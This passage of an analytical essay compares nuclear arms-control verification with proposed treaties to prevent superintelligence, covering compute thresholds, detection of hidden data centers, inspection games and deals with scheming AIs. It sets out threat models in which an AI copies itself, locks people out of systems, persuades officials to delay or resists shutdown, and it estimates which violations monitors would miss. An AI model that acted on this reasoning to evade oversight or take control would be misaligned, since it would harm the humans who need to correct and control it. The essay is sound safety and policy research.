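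The disagreement is then mostly about whether governments would act. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, judged enforcement harder and more important than verification, but did not treat this as a reason to give up on abolition. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of their proposals (2008) recommended that uncertainty about past stockpiles "should not freeze movement towards abolition." Acton (2011), in *Verification Challenges*, added that imperfect verification might be good enough if the response to violations was "swift, certain and effective."

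Acton admitted that inspections of suspicious sites on demand had a poor record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one in another member's territory, but in 14 years no member had done so. Acton counted only one special inspection requested by the IAEA, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused it. The agency did not request one in Syria despite very strong evidence of a secret reactor. Governments feared that the accused state would demand an inspection in return, and everyone feared finding nothing. Acton proposed using such inspections routinely so that requesting one would no longer be an accusation.

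A state that can rebuild its own arsenal does not have to wait for others to agree on a response. Fetter considered letting the former nuclear powers keep bomb components in monitored storage. If one of them removed its components, alarms would alert the others, who would assemble their own bombs, so the violator would gain little. But a stronger response can also make violations easier to hide and mistakes more dangerous. The laboratories and tritium plants that support this arrangement would give a secret program lawful cover, and a false alarm could start a race to rearm. Ford cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that such a race might even tempt someone to strike first.

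### Making the first step illegal

American planners had looked for a different solution in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants led by David Lilienthal to study international control. The result was Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

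The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not provide security. Peaceful and military atomic work share many of the same stages, so inspectors at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, whose motive would be "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task." Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

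The consultants therefore proposed to take dangerous activities away from nations. An international agency would own the uranium ore and run the plants that could make bomb material. Nobody else could lawfully do either, whatever the purpose. If anyone but the agency opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light," as the Acheson–Lilienthal report puts it, and other governments would not have to wait for evidence of how the mine's owner meant to use the ore.

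The ban makes evidence easier to interpret. If nations operate 100 lawful mines and one secretly supplies a bomb program, inspectors learn almost nothing from finding a mine. If all national mines are illegal, finding one proves a violation long before there is a bomb. This early warning was essential to the plan because other nations needed time to act.

The consultants wanted a country such as the United States to remain relatively secure even if the whole system collapsed. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would therefore have balanced the agency's plants and stockpiles among different regions, so that a country that seized those on its own soil would not have them all. The plan also depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The consultants wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

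Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946, and made punishment central to it. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to protect itself with a veto in the Security Council. The agency's plants, which made the system attractive, would also shorten the warning of a violation. Baruch was worried about time because another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing but only 12 months if it seized one of the plants, or much less if it had also prepared in secret.

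No one ever tried the plan. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban the bomb first and work out the controls afterward. According to the SIPRI study, the Americans regarded a promise to disarm without controls as empty, while the Soviets regarded inspection without disarmament as close to espionage. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, reports that the Soviet Union would not give up its veto and abstained when the proposal came to a vote on December 31. By early 1947 the plan had no chance of being adopted. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, but documents in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive suggest they were not sure an agreement was possible or even desirable.

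### When the other party is superintelligent

Everyone in the nuclear debate assumed that someone would still be able to respond to a violation. One hidden bomb could destroy a city, but other governments would still have their armies, their factories and the knowledge to build bombs. Baruch presumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb. The analogy with superintelligence fails here because a superintelligent AI that broke an agreement to leave humans in control might leave no one able to respond.

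The arms-control standard depended on small violations being harmless, large ones being detected in time, and an effective response being available. None of this is safe to assume about a superintelligent party.

A hidden missile gives its owner a limited advantage because it remains one missile, whereas a hidden copy of an AI might make further copies. If every copy made one more each week, a single copy would become about 1,000 in ten weeks. The size of a violation on the day it happens would then be a poor predictor of the damage it could do later.

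Many violations would still be trivial, such as using slightly more electricity than the agreement allowed, but it would be difficult to know which ones. Americans understood missiles as well as the Soviets did, so Nitze could argue that an untested missile would become unreliable. Barnard and colleagues held that a controlling agency must be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone trying to evade it. Humans overseeing a superintelligence fail this condition by definition. They could ask other AIs for help, but would then need a way to know that those AIs were reporting honestly.

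Warning is timely only if governments can notice a violation, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the violator succeeds. Suppose they need one month to notice, three to agree and six to act, or ten months in total. They would finish two months ahead of a violator that needs 12 months, as Baruch estimated, but eight months behind one that needs only two.

Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need to carry out a violation. If it had to build factories, it might need years, and humans would have many chances to notice. Copying itself to another data center might take hours. It could also prepare lawfully and break the agreement only at the last step. Fetter worried about this kind of breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability, even by ordinary states. He thought a country with a large nuclear industry could build weapons in less than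 a year, perhaps in a few months.

The response to a violation may be the weakest point. Hiding a few SS-20s would not have disabled the American arsenal, but an AI planning a decisive violation would have good reason to start by making sure that nobody could shut it down or cut it off from other computers. Fetter and Oelrich's nuclear violator has a similar aim. It needs many of its bombs to stop other states from rebuilding theirs, which would mean attacking bases and factories in several countries. An AI that already ran important computer systems might only need to lock people out of them. It might also persuade officials to wait, and governments have often been reluctant to act on violations even without such persuasion.

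This does not make r zero in every case. People could keep switches and power lines that no computer controls, and an AI that relied on human workers for electricity and new chips would have a lot to lose from an early conflict. These protections would weaken as people handed over more of the work, so a response that was credible when the agreement began might be useless ten years later. Time helps the monitors in the nuclear case, because hidden warheads deteriorate and people who know about them may talk, but a hidden AI could improve over the same period.

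Abolition seemed tolerable to several of the nuclear experts because states could rearm if another state cheated. That response would also work poorly for superintelligence. If one state secretly built a superintelligence, others could restart their own projects. But a rebuilt nuclear arsenal restores the old balance only because its owner controls it, whereas a superintelligence built in a hurry might be another party that nobody controls.

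### Detection without response

The residual-risk formula, v × (1 − d × r) × h, shows how the risk changes as the response fails. The table keeps the earlier example's values of 0.1 for v, the chance of an attempt, and 0.5 for h.

| Chance of stopping a detected violation (r) | Residual risk if d = 50% | Residual risk if d = 95% | Residual risk if d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
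| 40% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.75% | 4.53% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Improving detection from 50% to 100% removes two thirds of the risk when r is 80%, but only a twentieth when r is 10%. When r is zero, d drops out of the formula and the risk is v × h, because even with perfect detection people would only learn that they had lost.

Detection could still help indirectly if it came early enough to raise r. The Acheson–Lilienthal approach is still valuable because it moved the forbidden act back to a stage when other nations could respond. The same reasoning favors an agreement between states that forbids building a superintelligence over one that lets states wait to see how the system behaves. At the building stage, the violator is a government with a construction site, and other governments can respond to it in familiar ways.

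A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a violator has to get through two stages, first building the system and then using it to take control. If the chances of stopping it at each stage are q₁ and q₂, and the two are independent, the chance that nobody stops it is:

**(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂)**

Suppose monitors have a 60% chance of detecting the secret project in time, and governments then have an 80% chance of stopping it, so q₁ is 48%. If nobody can stop the finished system, q₂ is zero and the violator succeeds 52% of the time. Raising the chance of early detection to 90% cuts this to 28%, but improving detection at the second stage doesn't reduce it.

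An early ban has drawbacks. In 1946 nations would have had to give up mining their own uranium, and an AI treaty would forbid some work that might have been harmless. An AI ban also needs an equivalent of uranium, something that every violator must have and monitors can track. Large numbers of advanced chips are the obvious candidate, but tracking them would work only if nobody can build a dangerous system with a small number.

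None of this helps with a superintelligence that already exists, because the stage at which governments could most easily have stopped it is over. If r is close to zero, the risk is close to v × h, and h may be high. Fetter thought governments could tolerate hidden bombs if cheating seemed unlikely or unimportant. Cheating by a superintelligence would be important, so the case for the agreement would depend almost entirely on v, the chance that the AI would attempt a violation. The IAEA could make a similar judgment about South Africa because its inspectors understood the records and could see why the government wanted to disarm. With a superintelligence, humans would be judging the motives of a party far better at concealment than they are.

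## How large a hidden violation would proposed AI treaties miss?

Most detailed proposals for a treaty against building superintelligence would have monitors track computing power. Chips and calculations can be counted, so drafters can state in numbers how large a violation they are willing to miss, much as the IAEA does with its threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium.

### Why treaties count computation

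Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust the model's internal settings. A training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic steps of arithmetic. Governments care more about what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore propose limiting computation as a substitute, although they would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly.

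Large amounts of computation are also hard to hide. Daley points out that a leading training run needs chips, electricity and coordination, all of which can leave evidence before the model is finished. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only one company, ASML, can build. Monitors could therefore track new chips from the factory, roughly as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have tracked uranium from the mine.

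*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for limits on training to work, either of which could stop being true. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model that developers can train below the limit must be harmless.

### A limit of sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get inspectors' approval, but could do smaller runs freely. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10²³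 FLOP.

Inspectors can't enforce these limits on chips they don't know about. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The revised text also limits a cluster's memory. Rahman (2026) recommended this change in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* after finding that the limit on processing power alone would not prevent illegal training across many small clusters.

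The draft presumes that any unauthorized run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so other governments would not have to prove intent, just as they would not have had to with the "red light" in the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

Scher and colleagues estimate that someone with 16 unregistered H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned level of 10²⁴ in two years. They call the second "somewhat impractical" and think training on this scale probably poses minimal risk. The estimate is less reassuring for existing models, where the limit on further training is 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach that limit in about 73 days, so a person could take a freely available model and break the limit within three months without owning a cluster large enough to register.

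The limit of 16 chips is partly a compromise. Few individuals own that many, and the drafters thought a lower limit would be increasingly difficult to enforce. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says in a footnote that the limit is twice what the book describes as clearly safe, but likely still safe for some time.

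Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found four that would ban training above a stated size: MIRI's at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit at the processing speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Hidden cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
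|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 117 days |

A higher limit is much easier to verify, because a violator would need either a huge cluster or a lot of time to exceed it. But it lets developers lawfully train more dangerous models. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 15 times the computation used to train GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, according to an estimate Rahman cites.

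A violator could exceed the training limit without building a superintelligence. The IAEA could work out its 8-kilogram threshold from what a bomb requires, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they set their limit low to leave a margin. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could match the estimated computation for GPT-5 in about 77 days, but a run 100 times larger would take it 21 years. Missing such a cluster could be disastrous if a dangerous model needs only about as much computation as GPT-5, and tolerable if it needs 100 times more.

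### What monitors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of chips in monitored facilities, keeping new chips out of unmonitored ones, and finding facilities that are already hidden. They expect the third to fail first as violations require less computation. Inspectors can switch off data centers they know about, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips, but neither measure helps with facilities they haven't found.

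They conclude that monitors could still find most hidden facilities with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent if the owners make no special effort to conceal them. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A facility a tenth that size needs cooling equipment that resembles what hospitals and hotels use. Scher and colleagues similarly judged that finding 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, finding 1,000 is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

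The figure of 10,000 comes from one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses are too few to establish where detection begins to fail, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

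The larger problem is that a government breaking a treaty would try to hide its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, a range they describe as very uncertain. A cluster at the top of that range would exceed MIRI's limit in under three hours.

Counting chips gives another, much looser bound. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A cluster of a million H100s would need roughly a gigawatt of power, so nobody is likely to be hiding one. But the largest hidden facility that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out would need only a tenth of those chips. Scher and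 colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, although these probably have many owners.

Inspectors searching for small facilities would also face the problem of 1963, when there were too many suspicious tremors to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 known data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (enough for about 100 H100s). If inspectors could visit 200 randomly chosen sites a year, they would have a 20% chance each year of visiting the one illegal site among 1,000, but only a 1% chance if there were 20,000. Tips and intelligence would improve these odds, but the true list of suspects is longer, because a hidden data center would presumably not be on any register.

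Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine what governments would do after detecting a violation, so their work does not cover r in the residual-risk formula. It covers only part of d, because they ask whether monitors could find a facility but not how soon.

### Violators choose the easiest route

A treaty would not depend on satellites alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification:

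- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

They argue that the layers would be largely independent and that each, if governments fully implemented it, could verify compliance on its own.

Much depends on whether all six checks apply to the same violation. Suppose five of them each have a 99% chance of catching a violation and the sixth has a 70% chance. If a violator has to get past all six, and they fail independently, its chance of success is:

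**0.01⁵ × 0.3 = 0.00000000003**

That is 3 in 100 billion. But suppose instead that each check guards a different route to the forbidden model. The violator needs only one route, so it takes the one with the 70% check, and the chance of a missed violation is 30%. The average of the six checks, 94%, would overstate the chance of detection because it assumes that the violator picks a route at random. Raising the weak check to 80% would cut the chance of a missed violation by a third, while raising the other five from 99% to 100% would not change it.

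A real treaty would mix the two cases. Baker and colleagues separate checking declared uses of chips from making sure there are no undeclared ones. A developer could disguise a forbidden run inside a declared data center or carry it out in a hidden one, where the declared center's power sensors would not detect it. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could reveal either, but Baker and colleagues list the effectiveness of all three as unclear. They also expect violators could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. Hidden facilities therefore look like the 70% route, though nobody has measured the figure.

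Baker and colleagues also have a narrower scope than MIRI. They consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas MIRI's draft would regulate a cluster of 17 chips. Citing their six layers as evidence that governments could verify the MIRI draft would go beyond their result.

### Why a fixed limit gets less safe

All these figures describe what a given amount of computation can do today, but researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so the same computation produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year.

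At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would produce a model that would take 243 times as much computation to train today. A developer could comply with the treaty and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent. To keep the same level of safety, the parties would have to cut the limits to a third each year. The largest unregistered cluster allowed would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years.

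Detection would get harder on the same schedule. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips now, it would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. It would shrink from a size that is difficult to conceal to one that satellites may not notice.

The rate could be quite different under a treaty. It describes a period when researchers were free to look for more efficient methods and often published them, and a treaty might slow that progress. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress further.

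MIRI's draft therefore restricts both training and research into more efficient training. The research restriction is probably the hardest part to verify. A new algorithm needs no large building or power supply, so inspectors would have to watch researchers instead of chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they propose interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. Baker and colleagues could not establish the effectiveness of these methods.

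Daley notes that reasoning models can also do more without new training by spending more computation on each answer, which a limit on training does not restrict. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if later models could, monitors would have to check what people were using them for, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Leading models have improved a great deal since then.

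### More access can mean more suspicion

At the speeds in the table, a developer could easily finish a model and copy it before monitors discovered the violation. Daley calls such a late discovery "information, not a warning." He wants chips that report on their use during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

Daley's main argument is that giving monitors more access can make an agreement harder to reach. To check a training run, monitors may want to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them. This information could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will share less. Its rival is then less certain that it is complying, and domestic opponents of the treaty use the uncertainty to demand stricter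 verification. That requires still more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI worsens the problem because, although it helps monitors detect violations, it also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking data.

Daley builds on Gallagher's point that adequate verification is a political settlement. He proposes designing monitoring to show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible, and letting the inspected country check what the monitors collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

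The loop is plausible, but it doesn't always prevent an agreement. The United States accepted limited inspections in the INF treaty to protect its own secrets, and it could do so because a few hidden missiles would not have mattered much. Two governments that believe one hidden training run could be decisive have no equally obvious point at which to accept limits on inspection.

Governments might instead accept far more intrusion because the danger is so great. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested whether past governments had done this. They scored the strength of verification in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, using factors such as the number of checks, how much inspectors could see, and whether inspections were automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons.

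There are large exceptions, however. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons, scored 19. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, scored 36, above the average for high-risk weapons. The highest scores went to START I (59), its successor New START (57) and the INF treaty (54), all agreements between Washington and Moscow. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. Two rivals with similar power and reasons for suspicion demanded strict checks of each other, while agreements among many countries tended to be weaker even when the weapons were just as dangerous.

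The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its authors chose how much weight to give each feature, so the exact scores don't mean much. But the contrast between the nuclear treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention is too large for the weights alone to explain.

MIRI's draft has features of both kinds of agreement. The United States and China would run it and verify each other's compliance, which resembles the treaties that scored highest. But it would also have to cover every country where someone could hide a dangerous cluster, and that will eventually mean nearly all countries if better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips required. Wan and colleagues expect that oversight of the most advanced AI will probably remain selective and less intrusive than verification of the most dangerous weapons.

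## How likely must detection be to deter a party that could win everything?

Earlier examples fixed v, the chance that a party attempts a violation, at 10% regardless of how good the monitoring was. But a party that expects the others to stop it may never try, and the residual risk is then close to zero even if monitors would have missed some attempts. Whether it tries depends on what it could win, what it could lose, and how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

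### Inspection games

Mathematicians began to study this problem in the 1960s, for arms control. In their models, called inspection games, an inspector with limited resources watches an inspectee who gains by breaking a rule undetected. The field now also covers auditing and pollution control. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey the field and present it as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspectee can manipulate the data to hide a violation.

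Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends one of the earliest of these games, by the mathematician Melvin Dresher. The inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods. The inspectee can count the visits and violates at most once, and an inspection always catches a violation in the same period. Suppose that getting caught costs the inspectee as much as success would bring it. Against the best possible inspection schedule, its average gain is then:

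**gain = (n − 1 choose m) / [(n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose m)]**

Here "n choose m" is the number of ways to pick m periods out of n, and a gain of 1 is the value of certain success.

The 1963 numbers fit this game quite well. If the periods are the 12 months of a year, a violator would have an average gain of 10% with the seven inspections the Americans wanted and 55% with the three the Soviets offered. Both figures understate the violator's gain, because a real inspection could easily have missed a test that month.

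Seven inspections cover more than half the months but still leave some gain, because the violator can wait until they are used up. If the inspectors make their seventh visit in October, it can act in November without any risk. Under the best schedule, such an opportunity arises in about one year in ten, which is where the 10% comes from. One hidden nuclear test every ten years or so might have been tolerable. But if a single success were decisive, a patient violator would have about a 65% chance of getting its opportunity within ten years.

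The weakness is the fixed quota. If the inspectors instead tossed a coin every month to decide whether to visit, they would make only six visits a year on average, but a violator would face a 50% chance of inspection in every month and would gain nothing on average from a violation. A slightly higher chance of inspection would deter it. Governments that fear spying like quotas because quotas limit the number of visits, so those governments would find this change harder to accept.

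The inspector can also gain by announcing its strategy first. Without an announcement, if the inspectee always complied, the inspector would have no reason to keep paying for inspections, and once it stopped, the inspectee would have a reason to violate. Both sides therefore act partly at random, and some violations occur. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can avoid this by committing itself to a random schedule, announcing the odds of inspection but keeping the dates secret. The inspectee can then no longer hope that the inspector will relax and, in von Stengel's version, it complies for as long as the inspector has inspections left.

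Avenhaus and Okada (1992) point out in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that various international safeguards systems already work this way. But the commitment has to last, and after ten quiet years officials may see inspections of a compliant party as a waste of money, even though the inspections may be why it complies.

### When detection comes too late

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) adds a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose. In its model, inspectors make a fixed number of visits and may raise false alarms or miss violations. The paper gives the conditions under which any inspection strategy can deter violations.

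A simpler calculation shows why the critical time matters so much. Suppose inspectors arrive at unpredictable moments, once every T days on average, and a violation takes L days to become irreversible. The chance that at least one visit falls within those L days is:

**1 − e^(−L/T)**

With one visit a month on average, inspectors have a 95% chance of arriving during a violation that takes 90 days. The chance falls to 37% if the violation takes two weeks and 3% if it takes one day. To keep it at 95%, they would need to visit about every five days in the two-week case and every eight hours in the one-day case. Visits that frequent would have to give way to continuous monitoring by machines. These figures overstate the protection inspections provide, because governments need some of the time before the violation is complete to respond.

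### The deterrence condition

Three values determine how high the stopping probability, q, has to be to deter a violation. W is what a successful violation is worth to the party considering it, C is what compliance is worth, and P is what the party ends up with if the others stop it.

If the party violates, it gets P with probability q and W otherwise. Its average result is q × P + (1 − q) × W. It does at least as well by complying if:

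**C ≥ q × P + (1 − q) × W**

Solving for q gives the deterrence condition:

**q ≥ (W − C) / (W − P)**

Suppose winning everything is worth 100 and a failed attempt leaves the party with nothing. The condition then requires q to be at least 80% if compliance is worth 20, and at least 99% if compliance is worth only 1. The table also shows the case where the other parties punish a failed attempt severely enough to make it worth −100.

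| Value of complying (C) | Needed q if a failed attempt is worth 0 | Needed q if a failed attempt is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 49.5% |
| 20 | 80% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 90 | 10% | 5% |

Because q also depends on the response, detection alone may not be enough. If governments would stop only 90% of the violations they detect, even perfect detection cannot deter a party that gets less than 10 from complying and faces no punishment. Since a violator picks the least guarded route, q has to be the probability of stopping a violation on that route.

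False alarms raise the q needed for deterrence. In Avenhaus and Okada's model, a false alarm harms a party that is behaving legally, which lowers the value of complying. Suppose C is 20 for an AI that the monitors leave alone, but the monitors wrongly accuse and shut down one compliant AI in ten. Compliance is then worth 18 on average, and the needed q rises from 80% to 82%. If they wrongly accused half, it would rise to 90%. Monitors who lower their threshold for suspicion may therefore raise both q and the q they need.

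### Why punishment may be unavailable

In the table, punishment halves the needed probability of detection. States can punish each other to some extent, through sanctions or, at the extreme, war. But punishment works only on a party whose attempt to win fails. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other, and reject it as unenforceable because, after a breach, there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue."

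A party that expects to win gives little weight to what happens if it loses. Suppose winning is worth 100 to it (W) and complying is worth 20 (C). If it sees a 40% chance of failure, failure would have to be worth −100 to make it comply. At a 10% chance, failure would have to be worth −700, and at 1%, −7,900. It isn't obvious that humans could do anything that bad to an AI, apart from things that no decent government should do to a being that might be able to suffer. Threats on this scale could also encourage powerful AIs to make threats of their own.

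Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, also argue that the threat of punishment adds no deterrence if the AI expects equally bad treatment for complying. Under current law an AI is its developer's property, and a developer that finds the AI's goals defective will want to shut it down or retrain it, even if it has obeyed every rule. In the deterrence condition, C is then no higher than P, so the needed q is 100%, because any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

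They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. In their illustration, humans and an AI get 3,000 each if neither attacks and 1,000 each if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack.

This bleak starting point depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein say that other games could describe the situation and that they chose the hardest one to solve. An AI that expects to run for years while achieving some of what it wants has something to lose, so its C is above its P even without new laws.

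Humans might also reduce the prize. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which could hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. If a conflict would destroy half of what the AI hoped to gain, W would fall from 100 to 50 and the needed q from 80% to 60%. They add that even an unreliable off switch would help, because it makes attacking less attractive. However, a false alarm could trigger such a system and destroy chip factories.

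### How much is everything worth?

We have so far assumed that the value of a prize is proportional to its size, so 100 units of resources are worth five times as much as 20. Few people value money that way. Most would take a guaranteed $20 million over a one-in-four chance of $100 million, although the gamble pays $25 million on average. A party that is cautious in this way is easier to deter.

If value grows as the square root of resources, winning 100 units is worth 10 and keeping 20 units is worth about 4.5. The probability of detection needed for deterrence, q, then falls from 80% to about 55%, even though the offers and threats stay the same.

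But the prize may be far larger than 100. An AI that took over might control the resources of the whole planet, and eventually of other solar systems, while one that complied might get a data center. The table shows the q needed to deter a party that keeps 20 units if it complies and nothing if it violates and the others stop it.

| How the party values resources | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000,000 |
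|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 80% | 99.998% |
| As the square root of the amount | 55% | 99.6% |
| With an upper limit | 40% | 50% |

In the last row, the value of x units is x / (x + 20), which approaches a maximum of 1 as x grows. Since 20 units already provide half of that maximum, the needed q never rises above 50%, however large the prize. The square root has no maximum, so ordinary caution about risk helps little when the prize is enormous. A party that always values more is therefore the hardest to deter, and the safest to deal with is one whose wants humans can mostly satisfy.

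Nobody knows which kind a superintelligence would be. More is known about governments, whose leaders mostly want things that have limits, such as security and staying in office. Their estimates of W and C also depend on what they believe about AI. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and the status quo at 40, so deterring it takes a q of 60%. If its scientists convince it that a secretly built superintelligence would have a 50% chance of escaping its control and leaving it with nothing, W falls to 50 and the needed q to 20%. If they convince it that the chance is above 60%, W falls below C and the government has no reason to violate the agreement.

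Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. If the same government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other side is cheating and will win, complying is worth only 20 to it, and the needed q goes back up to 80% even if W stays at 100. Monitoring between states therefore also serves to persuade each government that it won't lose by keeping its word.

### Paying an AI to comply

If humans can't raise q or make failure worse, they can still raise C. Researchers have begun to work out what offering a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) something in return for good behavior would involve.

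If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, the deterrence condition requires an offer worth at least (1 − q) × W, the AI's chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize. An AI with a 1% chance of taking over would need an offer worth at least 1% of the prize. With a 50% chance it would need at least half, and with a 99% chance nearly all of it.

This is the main reason most proposals concern AIs too weak to take over. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris consider AIs that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can't wait until it is stronger, because its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model that may have quite different goals. The researchers suggest paying it to reveal evidence of its own misalignment, report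 security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. The payment would be a donation to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until humans had better tools and could check from old records whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

Stastny and his co-authors expect a powerful AI to ignore such offers and try to take over if it values each additional resource as much as the last. An AI that values each additional resource less might still accept. Under the square-root rule, an AI with a 50% chance of winning would accept a quarter of everything, and one with a 1% chance would accept a ten-thousandth.

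These amounts are enough only if the AI trusts the offer. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will honor it, and values resources in proportion to their quantity, the offer has to double. An AI with a 1% chance of winning would then need 2% of everything, which humans could still give. One with a 60% chance would need 120%, so no offer could be large enough.

Cleo Nardo's *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* examines trust in more detail, using the example of an AI that wants exactly seventeen tungsten cubes on the moon on Christmas Day 2100. Humans promise to build them if they can verify in 2099 that the AI behaved well from 2026 to 2030. If the AI defies them, it may take over and build the cubes itself. If it fails to take over, it may still get the cubes, as long as nobody ever finds out what it tried.

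Detection has a different purpose here from the one it has in the stopping probability. It can come decades later and still be useful, as long as humans have stayed in control, because it decides whether they pay. Let τ be the AI's chance of taking over if it tries, t the chance that humans keep their promise, D the chance that they eventually identify an AI that defied them, and f the chance that they wrongly condemn one that complied. If both sides would be able to build the cubes and neither risks mutual destruction, complying is better for the AI when:

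**t × (1 − f) > τ + t × (1 − τ) × (1 − D)**

The left side is the AI's chance of getting the cubes by complying. The right side is its chance of taking over plus its chance of failing undetected and still collecting the reward. The table shows how much trust the AI needs if humans wrongly condemn 5% of compliant AIs.

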